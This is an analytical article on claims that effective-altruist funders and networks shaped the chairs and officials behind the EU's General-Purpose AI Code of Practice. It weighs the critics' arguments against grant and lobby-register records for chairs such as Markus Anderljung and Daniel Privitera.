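# Accusations of effective-altruist influence over the chairs of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

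## The Code of Practice, its thirteen drafters and effective altruism

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, appointed them and ran the process. Critics have said that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, pushed those rules towards catastrophic risks and away from fundamental rights, with help from funders and institutes linked to the movement. Some of these critics are referring to the thirteen drafters, and others to officials at the AI Office.

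### What the AI Act asks of providers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other businesses build them into their own products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a provider.

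Article 53, in the Commission's consolidated version of July 2026, requires every provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give usable information to businesses that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the models pose systemic risk.

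Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), though a provider can contest this. Farrell and Emborg (August 2025) cited an estimate of 11 providers worldwide above this threshold. They are not outside observers, as they work on AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute. Article 55 gives these providers further duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* specifies that they must evaluate their models with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model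 against cyberattack.

Much of the later dispute stems from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which Article 55 uses. The definition names harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society more broadly. Large-scale discrimination can therefore qualify, as can a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and the definition does not rank them. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which leaves room to dispute whether harms that weaker models also cause count.

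The Act leaves the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and should address the type and nature of the systemic risks. Whoever drafts the code therefore helps to decide which harms companies must look for. The final Code sets these out in a mandatory list of systemic risks that every provider following the Safety and Security chapter must assess.

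### What a provider gains by signing

European standards bodies will eventually write technical standards for these duties, but Farrell and Emborg do not expect them before August 2027. Until then, providers that sign the Code can use it as their evidence of compliance. Those that do not sign have to prove compliance some other way and have the Commission assess the proof.

Signing has practical advantages too. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it promised to treat those that had not fully implemented it in the first year as acting in good faith. Farrell and Emborg add that the Commission may count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine, and that non-signatories may face more requests for information. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, began on 2 August 2026.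 Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the early signatories, while Meta refused to sign.

The Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, which is legally correct. In practice, the Code will shape what large companies do because it offers the easiest route to compliance. This influence is the main reason its authorship is worth arguing about.

The drafters did not have the last word, however. The EU AI Act as adopted told the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, to judge whether a code covered the legal duties. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, date that assessment to 1 August 2025, and the result was favourable. (An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has since moved the judgement to the Commission, which must take the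 utmost account of the Board's opinion.)

### The thirteen chairs

The AI Office divided the work among four working groups, each with its own chairs and vice-chairs. "The chairs" below means all thirteen of them. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The other three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. "The safety chairs" means the nine chairs and vice-chairs of these three groups. The accusation mainly concerns them, because they drafted the choice of risks.

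The posts in the table come from the Commission's announcement, which Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* reproduces.

| Working group | Name | Role | Country | Post at appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver | Co-chair (transparency) | Spain | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert | Co-chair (copyright) | Germany | Professor of civil, commercial and information law, Goethe University Frankfurt |
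| 1 | Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair (transparency) | US | Society Lead, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair (copyright) | France | Professor of law, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Chair | Austria | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | Italy | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
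| 2 | Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | Germany | Independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | Italy and Germany | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | Canada | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Chair | Netherlands | Fellow, Stanford Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centred AI |
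| 4 | Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| 4 | Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Germany | PhD candidate, Stanford University |

The Commission's biography of Anderljung mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, only among earlier posts, but Farrell and Emborg list Anderljung as its Director of Policy and Research.

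The AI Office said it had chosen the chairs for their expertise and independence, and had also considered geography and gender. The chairs were unpaid, although a group of consultancies supplied support staff. Farrell and Emborg call the chairs the "pen holders", who turned everyone else's comments into one text.

### From appointment to publication

The process began in July 2024 with a public consultation. Applications to be a chair closed on 25 August, and on 30 September the Commission named the thirteen and held an online opening plenary with nearly 1,000 people. Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that three members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right, liberal and Green groups, had written to the Commission the week before to ask how it was selecting chairs.

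The schedule was tight. The AI Office (2024) had allowed nine months in its call for participants, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The chairs' first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), the second on 19 December, and the third on 11 March 2025, with comments open until 30 March. The third draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

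The chairs then missed the legal deadline. They presented the final text at a closing plenary on 3 July, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The number of commitments had by then fallen to 12, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, some 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. There were many opportunities to comment, but the number of submissions does not show whose comments changed the text.

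### Effective altruism, longtermism and Open Philanthropy

The philosopher William MacAskill (2017), who helped to define the effective altruism movement, describes it in *Effective Altruism* as a project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, bases its case on the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others for the same money. On that premise, the choice of cause matters more than the effort put into it.

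The definition does not mention AI. Part of the movement came to the subject through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect whether and how they live. On this view, extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent all those later people from existing.

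Suppose, for illustration, that a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. It would save about 8,000 lives in expectation if we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and about a million if we include a trillion people who might live later. The more future people we count, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify the work. A person who cares only about people alive today can still find the project worthwhile for the 8,000 lives.

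That argument covers extinction risks in general. Many longtermists consider AI the leading one this century, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes. Neglect is another reason to focus on AI. *What is effective altruism?* explains that people in the movement look for problems that others ignore, and gives the example of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The weak point in the case for prioritizing AI is the probability of catastrophe. If the arguments for an AI catastrophe fail, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of the money.

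Open Philanthropy is the grant-maker that put much of this thinking into practice. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has given over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz, and that it compares causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how far money can help. Much of the spending goes to causes unrelated to AI, including malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the effective altruism community among the recipients.

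Coefficient Giving also says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, starting in 2015. If so, a link between the funder and an AI safety researcher is weak evidence of what that researcher believes, because a large early funder in a small field will have links to many people in it.

There is nonetheless a serious case that the community has influence out of proportion to its size. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They traced the community's influence to close-knit networks and shared jargon, and warned of a monoculture in which people rely heavily on trust and reputation. These findings about the community do not establish what any individual member did, let alone someone on its edge.

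### The AI ethics tradition

Another body of research, AI ethics, starts from harms that AI systems already cause, such as facial recognition that fails more often on some faces, personal data collected without consent, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. They trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people, and say effective altruism has heavily influenced the field. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served.

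In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared almost only in ethics papers, and catastrophic risk only in safety papers. About 95% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Open hostility was rare, although ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%). A language model did this classification, and the two researchers checked its scores on 272 of the papers.

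Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern in co-authorship, with 83% of collaborations in a set of 6,442 conference papers staying within one camp. The camps still overlap, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared ground on transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and they call it an oversimplification to suppose that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. A chair's concern about catastrophic risk does not by itself make them an effective altruist.

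The sharpest dispute between the fields is over attention. The ethics side complains that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and political time from people whom AI is harming now, many of them already disadvantaged. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something a developer can test. Both complaints matter for a list of risks that companies must assess, because a company's evaluation team has limited time and a risk that nobody knows how to measure is awkward to put in a compliance document. The ethics tradition and the wording of the AI Act both concern fundamental rights, so the place of those rights on the list became the test of whose priorities had won.

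### Three questions in one accusation

The accusation that effective altruism captured the Code combines three claims. The first is that some of the chairs had ties to the movement's funders or organisations, which can mostly be checked against dated records of grants, salaries and fellowships. The second is that those ties changed the text. Testing this requires the successive drafts, the comments on them, and some idea of who else wanted the same changes. The third is that the text gives too much weight to catastrophic risks. That depends on the law and on how likely and how bad the various harms are, and knowing a chair's background helps little with either.

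Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. A chair with a grant from Open Philanthropy could have written the same list of risks the AI Office would have asked for anyway. Another chair could have had no such tie but already been convinced that AI catastrophe matters most, and written that view into every draft. And a list shaped substantially by one movement's money could still name the right risks.

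## What the accusers claimed and how the accused answered

The accusation began in Washington and London, about a year before the Commission named the chairs. Reporters looked at who paid the people advising governments on AI, found funders linked to effective altruism, and asked whether the money had drawn officials' attention towards catastrophic risk. A journalist in Brussels later reasoned the same way about EU officials. Nobody seems to have made the accusation in print against a named chair of the Code.

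### Washington and London, 2023

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised Politico's October 2023 report on Open Philanthropy's presence in Washington. The grant-maker was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had such a fellow. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to a fourth senator's office.

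Salaries leave records, so outsiders can check them. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay for fellows in Congress and the federal government. It is harder to show that the pay influenced policy. Critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain tech companies sooner, but Lazzaro's column identifies no provision that a fellow wrote or blocked, and it includes no reply from Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro also discusses the fellowships alongside corporate lobbying, on which five tech companies spent nearly $69 million in 2022, as if the foundation and the companies wanted the same laws. Critics in Europe would later disagree about whether they did.

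Other American articles fit the pattern less closely. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked an appointment at the US AI Safety Institute and linked President Biden's executive order on AI to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* concerned an official on loan from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The university kept paying the official's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the official's home institution but did not pay for the government work.

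The British version of the accusation came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body set up to study the most capable models. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) covers some of the same people, so the two are effectively one source. The Citizens alleged that the taskforce included followers of effective altruism and might neglect the harms AI was already causing. But much of its evidence concerned ordinary business interests. Two founders of DeepMind had invested in a company that one adviser had co-founded, and The Citizens could not establish whether a researcher who had left OpenAI still had a financial interest in it. The responsible government department did not reply to The Citizens' questions.

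The Byline Times article discusses Yoshua Bengio, who became chair of Working Group 3 a year later, mainly because Google had funded Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. It reported that Google had given Mila $10 million in three rounds since 2016. It also mentioned a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Mila that a former student of Bengio's had helped to obtain. The article treated the grant as evidence of the student's ties to effective altruism and did not call Bengio an effective altruist. Google gave Mila about four times as much, so anyone who infers Bengio's loyalties from Mila's donors needs a reason to give Open Philanthropy more weight.

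An October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, also mentions Bengio. It counts him and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, among the "AI safety people" who warn of disaster. The essay attributes effective altruism to some members of a wealthy tech elite that it says amplifies such warnings, but not to Bengio.

### Brussels before and during the drafting

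The Brussels think tank CEPS took up the theme in January 2024, weeks after negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI Act. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) attacks longtermism as a philosophy and accuses no individual. Policy analysts normally give a benefit less weight the more distant and uncertain it is. CEPS argued that longtermists apply no such discount, so that preventing one worst case crowds out every other goal, including protection against pandemics and climate change.

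The argument confuses discounting future lives with weighting outcomes by their probability. Someone can value a future life as much as a present one and still multiply each outcome by its probability, as longtermists do in their calculations. CEPS's complaint that a single scenario gets all the attention is stronger.

CEPS thought EU regulators had not been swayed. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had alluded to human extinction in a 2023 speech, but the idea did not appear in the Act. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, remembers more of an effect. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which draws on an interview he gave in September 2025, member states were a week from settling their position on the Act when ChatGPT appeared. The result was "enormous time pressure" and talk of "apocalyptic scenarios", and lawmakers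 added rules for general-purpose AI to a nearly finished text. In this account the problems came from alarm and haste, with no mention of effective altruism. If Mazzini is right, fear of extreme risks had already helped to shape the law that the chairs later had to work from.

In early 2025, while the code was still being drafted, Laura Caroli applied the label "effective altruists" to some of the participants. Caroli was then a senior fellow at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the article, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, after the second draft. It sorts the civil society organisations into three groups: "effective altruists or long-termists", who wanted strong safety measures for the most advanced models; traditional consumer and human-rights groups; and rightsholders. The article names no organisation under the first label. The label is not an accusation, since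 these groups were taking part as openly as the others.

Caroli's account weakens CEPS's claim that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act". A year later, the groups that Caroli called longtermist were asking for stricter duties under the Act. They wanted providers to get an outside assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk. Companies called this unworkable, and the second draft required it only in a residual set of cases, so the chairs had moved away from the longtermist position on this point.

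The second draft told providers to describe how they dealt with child sexual abuse material, copyrighted works and personal data in their training data, none of which is a catastrophic risk. In the one remark Caroli made about the drafters' own leanings, Caroli suggested that this choice revealed a lot about the "sensitivities of the stakeholders and the drafters".

### What critics said about the chairs

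No known published article accuses a named chair of the Code of acting for effective altruism. Searches under the names of Bengio, Schaake and Anderljung found none. Nobody has run the same search for the other ten, so such an article may exist. The closest are the two 2023 pieces that mention Bengio, which predate the Code.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), which defends the Code, acknowledges a different accusation. Parts of civil society accused the Code's "architects" and the AI Office of granting privileges, a complaint the paper places among worries about tech companies' influence. In spring 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that large tech companies enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission denied that companies had more access than others, Euronews (2025) reported.

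This charge is hard to reconcile with the one about effective altruism. If the chairs gave way to the companies, they weakened the safety duties that the longtermist groups wanted to strengthen. Both charges could be true of different parts of the text, but a critic who makes both has to say which.

The chairs' public replies were about the drafts. In March 2025, after a group of lawmakers sent a letter about the third draft, Schaake told Fortune (2025) that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope and that the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders" on the final version. The AI Office said in September 2024 that it had chosen the chairs for their expertise and independence. This only asserts what the accusers dispute, but at the time nobody had publicly alleged effective-altruist influence.

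Defenders have tended to point to the Code itself. Chatham House argued that it could help shape AI governance worldwide. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, introduced the nine safety chairs by their work on AI evaluation, risk management and policy, and praised the Code as comprehensive and signed by leading companies. FAR.AI belongs to the field whose influence is in question, and praise for the Code does not address the accusation about who wrote it.

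### What the companies objected to

Companies had a motive to discredit the drafters because the code would affect their businesses, but the companies' published objections concern the text and the procedure.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The complaint was fair as a headcount, since Caroli put industry at roughly 20% of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that headcount was the wrong measure, because the companies had their own workshops with the chairs. Google later said the final Code came closer than the early drafts to supporting Europe's economic goals. It still objected to steps that would slow approvals, requirements that could expose trade secrets, and departures from EU copyright law, a subject outside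 the safety chairs' remit.

In February 2025, when the chairs had not yet published their third draft, Meta ruled out signing. Tech Policy Press published an argument that American companies were threatening not to sign in order to weaken the Code and to show support for a US government hostile to European digital rules. On that argument, who drafted the Code made little difference to Meta's decision. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked for flexible and proportionate rules and described the drafting as a unique chance for stakeholders to help shape the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for substantial revisions to keep the Code within the scope of the Act and make its measures less prescriptive.

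None of these statements mentions effective altruism or questions the chairs' motives. The complaint that a draft goes beyond the Act is a legal one, and anyone can test it by comparing the two texts. Drafters may overreach because they are cautious, hurried, or under pressure from rightsholders. A drafter devoted to preventing catastrophe could also stay within the Act, since its definition of systemic risk can cover catastrophes. Rights groups' objection to the list of risks is likewise about the text. A critic who cites any of these objections to support the accusation has to show the link to effective altruism separately.

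### AlgorithmWatch and the uses of alarm

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has set out a detailed European case against effective altruism in AI policy. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, names Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as influential organisations but does not mention the chairs.

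They object above all to the arithmetic behind longtermism. They argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from experts' personal judgements, whereas the odds of a coin toss can be established by repeated trials. They also say the method treats rights as quantities that a large enough benefit can outweigh, which contradicts the view that no benefit can outweigh a right.

Müller and Spielkamp also object that a method favouring risks with short, easily modelled causes will tend to miss how rights violations can threaten human survival, which should concern longtermists too. Such violations can erode democracy, and a weakened democracy may fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They accept that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. They also accept that AI companies are right to test whether their models could help someone make biological or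 nuclear weapons.

Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company can worry about superintelligence without risking its profits, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. They say this worry also makes the company look responsible while it avoids being held to account for what its products do now. For evidence of political influence, they return to the US example of the Open Philanthropy fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators in Politico's report. They ask European readers to imagine a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then takes charge of the Parliament's AI legislation, but the paper gives no actual European case of such a placement.

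*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) added a history to AlgorithmWatch's argument in April 2026. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and the executives look indispensable. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives kept to it. Von der Leyen adopted the language of existential risk that September, and a few months later she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this strategy in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working and kept telling it. The article criticizes the companies and doesn't mention effective altruism.

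The debate over the Code fits this argument poorly. If alarm about catastrophe shielded companies from regulation, they should have been comfortable with the groups demanding strict safety duties. But Caroli found that most companies disagreed with those groups over outside assessment, although Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sided with the longtermist groups. AlgorithmWatch could answer that companies resist every duty and that duties aimed at rare catastrophes still cost them less than others. That may be true, but neither text compares the costs.

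### The AI Office's safety unit

The most direct European version of the charge appeared on 25 March 2026, more than eight months after the Commission published the Code. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that "many officials" in the AI Office's safety unit "have effective altruism links", and that the movement's focus on catastrophe held "increasing sway" and could influence how the Commission regulates AI companies. MLex, a subscription news service about regulation, published the article and labels it as comment.

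The public opening of the MLex article names no official or chair. It does not define "links", which could mean a former salary, a research grant, a student discussion group or a declared belief. It also gives no figure for "many" or for the size of the unit. The full article, available to subscribers, may give more detail. No published reply from the AI Office has been found.

Even if the observation about staff is accurate, ordinary recruitment could explain it, because a unit responsible for the safety of advanced models will hire from AI safety research, where links to Open Philanthropy are common. To show more than that, a critic would need to compare the unit's staff with the pool of qualified applicants, or find decisions that the links explain better than the officials' expertise does.

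Bertuzzi's article is also about enforcement, though readers could easily extend its claim to the chairs because the AI Office appointed them and ran the drafting. The article would count as evidence about the Code only if someone showed that the officials who worked in the safety unit in March 2026 were already there in September 2024 and had a say in choosing the chairs.

### The American attacks and the counter-charge

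By then American officials had begun to use the label against AI regulation in general. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for American opinion. A poll comparing two countries cannot show that grants caused the difference. The funder's side replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

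The attacks grew broader in September 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collected several of them. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the US military into submission, and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology "dangerous". These statements are about American power and the US military, and are not evidence about who wrote the rules in Brussels.

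Nolan and Forlini also report the counter-charge that Trump and other opponents of regulation now use attacks on effective altruism to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They note that this anxiety extends far beyond the movement, citing a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

The counter-charge is persuasive as a description of the Trump administration. It does not work as a general reply, because AlgorithmWatch and CEPS attack the same movement and want firm rules for AI. An accuser's motive also doesn't affect whether an official once received a grant.

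The two groups of critics also contradict each other. Sacks believes that talk of doom leads to regulation that hurts the industry, while Kayser-Bril believes that it protects the industry from regulation. They even disagree about the movement's allies. In September 2025 Müller and Spielkamp wrote that its ideas suited the political activity of the current US administration, and a year later that administration was denouncing the movement.

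### From a shared outlook to deliberate steering

These critics use similar words for claims that need very different amounts of proof. The table lists the claims in order of how much proof they need, from least to most.

| Claim | What it asserts | Closest published example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlook | A person fears catastrophic risk, as many effective altruists do | Schneier on Security on Bengio, without the label | The person's own statements |
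| Tie | A person or their employer had money, a job or a fellowship from a linked organisation | Byline Times on the UK taskforce | Dated records of grants and employment |
| Concentration | So many people in one body have ties that other views lose ground | Bertuzzi on the AI Office's safety unit | Staff numbers, set against the pool of qualified people |
| Placement | A funder pays for people to work where officials make the rules | Politico on Congress, as Lazzaro reports it | The terms of the fellowships and who chose the fellows |
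| Deliberate steering | A person used a post to bend a text towards the movement's aims | None found for the Code | Drafts, comments and messages that show the change and the reason for it |

Saying that the chairs share an outlook with effective altruists is hardly an accusation, because people come to fear catastrophe for many reasons. Any ties to the movement deserve more attention here than they might elsewhere, because the chairs were unpaid and each needed another income during the ten months of work. It is reasonable to ask where that income came from.

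The charge that too many of the chairs held similar views is the most plausible one and the hardest to rebut, because it requires no bad faith. Nine people who all regard loss of control over AI as a serious danger might honestly write a one-sided list of risks, and it would not matter much whether a grant-maker had paid any of them. The remedy would also differ, since disclosure rules reveal payments but don't stop a panel from agreeing too readily.

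Nobody has published evidence that a funder paid for a chair to do the drafting, which is what placement would mean in the sense of the Washington fellowships. Nor has anyone published evidence of deliberate steering, which would require that a chair put the movement's aims ahead of the task the AI Office had set and that the text changed as a result.

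## Evidence from funding and employment records

Four of the nine safety chairs appear to have had a tie to an organisation that received Open Philanthropy money while they were drafting the Code. They are Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Marta Ziosi and Nitarshan Rajkumar. A fifth chair, Daniel Privitera, runs an institute whose disclosed main donors do not include Open Philanthropy. No personal grant to any of the five has turned up.

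The grant records of the other eight chairs remain unchecked. These chairs are Samwald, Zacherl, Schaake and Reuel, who were safety chairs, and all four transparency and copyright chairs. The evidence on them comes mainly from the biographies that the Commission published when it appointed them, which list jobs but give almost no information about funders. That lack of information is not evidence for or against effective-altruist funding.

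### What counts as a tie

One way to judge the strength of a financial tie is by what the chair would lose if the funder disliked the Code's text. By this measure, a personal grant is the strongest tie, because the funder chose that person and can decline to renew. A salary from an institute that the funder supports comes next. The strength of that tie depends on how much of the institute's budget the funder covers, and on whether the grant pays for general costs or for someone else's project.

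A grant to the wider university is usually very weak evidence of influence over a particular researcher. Open Philanthropy has given Oxford about $9 million in two awards for malaria vaccines, more than it gave the university's AI governance institute, but a malaria grant is not evidence about an AI researcher elsewhere in the university. A past job may leave loyalties but no longer pays anything, and a shared paper or public statement shows what people think or whom they know, without involving any payment.

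Anderljung and Privitera make a useful pair to take through all of these types, because the records point in opposite directions.

### Markus Anderljung and GovAI

The strongest institutional tie on record is between Open Philanthropy and GovAI, the research institute where Anderljung has worked. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling almost $13 million. Most of the money was for general support, so GovAI could spend it on salaries, rent or anything else it needed.

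Much of this funding arrived during the drafting. GovAI received $1 million in two awards dated November 2024 and another $3.4 million in February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2.8 million in the month before the Commission published the final text. These awards total $7.2 million in under ten months. The full amount is higher, because the funder also mentions an award in May 2025 and one in October 2024 that may be the $2.5 million described by Open Philanthropy (2024).

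Open Philanthropy had also given GovAI general support in 2020 and 2023, well before there was a Code to influence, so the later awards look like renewals and their timing is less suspicious than it seems. The grant lists do not show what share of GovAI's income came from Open Philanthropy, which is the figure a critic would most want.

Some of the money has an explicit link to effective altruism. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of Open Philanthropy's $450,000 grant in 2020, which was to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. Longterm Wiki, a secondary database, records in *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* that GovAI received about $116,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 through the Effective Ventures Foundation. The fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

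The Commission listed GovAI among Anderljung's earlier posts, but Farrell and Emborg called him a director there. If he was a director throughout the drafting, an institute with heavy support from Open Philanthropy was paying him while he worked on the Code unpaid. A dated CV or staff list would show whether his GovAI salary was current or past.

The remaining types of evidence add less. GovAI received its grants directly, so grants to the wider university are not relevant. Anderljung's other past employers include the UK Cabinet Office, where he was on secondment, and the consultancy EY in Sweden. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has about thirty authors, including Anderljung and his fellow vice-chair Anka Reuel. Mila's page *Nitarshan Rajkumar* lists it among Rajkumar's publications. None of these records includes a statement by Anderljung about effective altruism.

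### Daniel Privitera and the KIRA Center

Privitera founded and runs the KIRA Center in Berlin. Because KIRA lobbies the German government, it has to file its finances with the German parliament's lobby register. The figures below come from three annual filings that together cover the whole drafting period: the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), for 2023, and two later versions of the same entry (2025, 2026).

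| Year | All donations | GTR Foundation | Reinhard Wiesemann | Other named donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | €70,000–80,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €10,000–20,000 | None |
| 2024 | €140,000–150,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €50,000–60,000 | Joel Richard, €40,000–50,000 |
| 2025 | €170,000–180,000 | €110,000–120,000 | €30,000–40,000 | Mercator Stiftung, €10,000–20,000 |

The register does not list Open Philanthropy among KIRA's donors. This is not conclusive, because the register lists only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total. A donor could have given KIRA almost €15,000 in 2024 without being named. KIRA also reported some business income for 2023 and 2024 that the register does not itemise, and the filings do not show who finances the GTR Foundation, which supplied roughly two thirds of KIRA's donations in 2025. Even so, a large undisclosed donation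 from Open Philanthropy would be hard to reconcile with these figures. KIRA's donations in its best year came to less than a tenth of GovAI's grant that June.

Privitera has few other known ties. KIRA has no university backing. His biography on Sharing4Good, which reproduces the Commission's biographies, lists no earlier employer and describes him as lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. That report had 75 expert authors and the backing of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Nuria Oliver, the transparency co-chair, sat on its advisory panel, so a link to the report does not distinguish the safety chairs from the comparison group.

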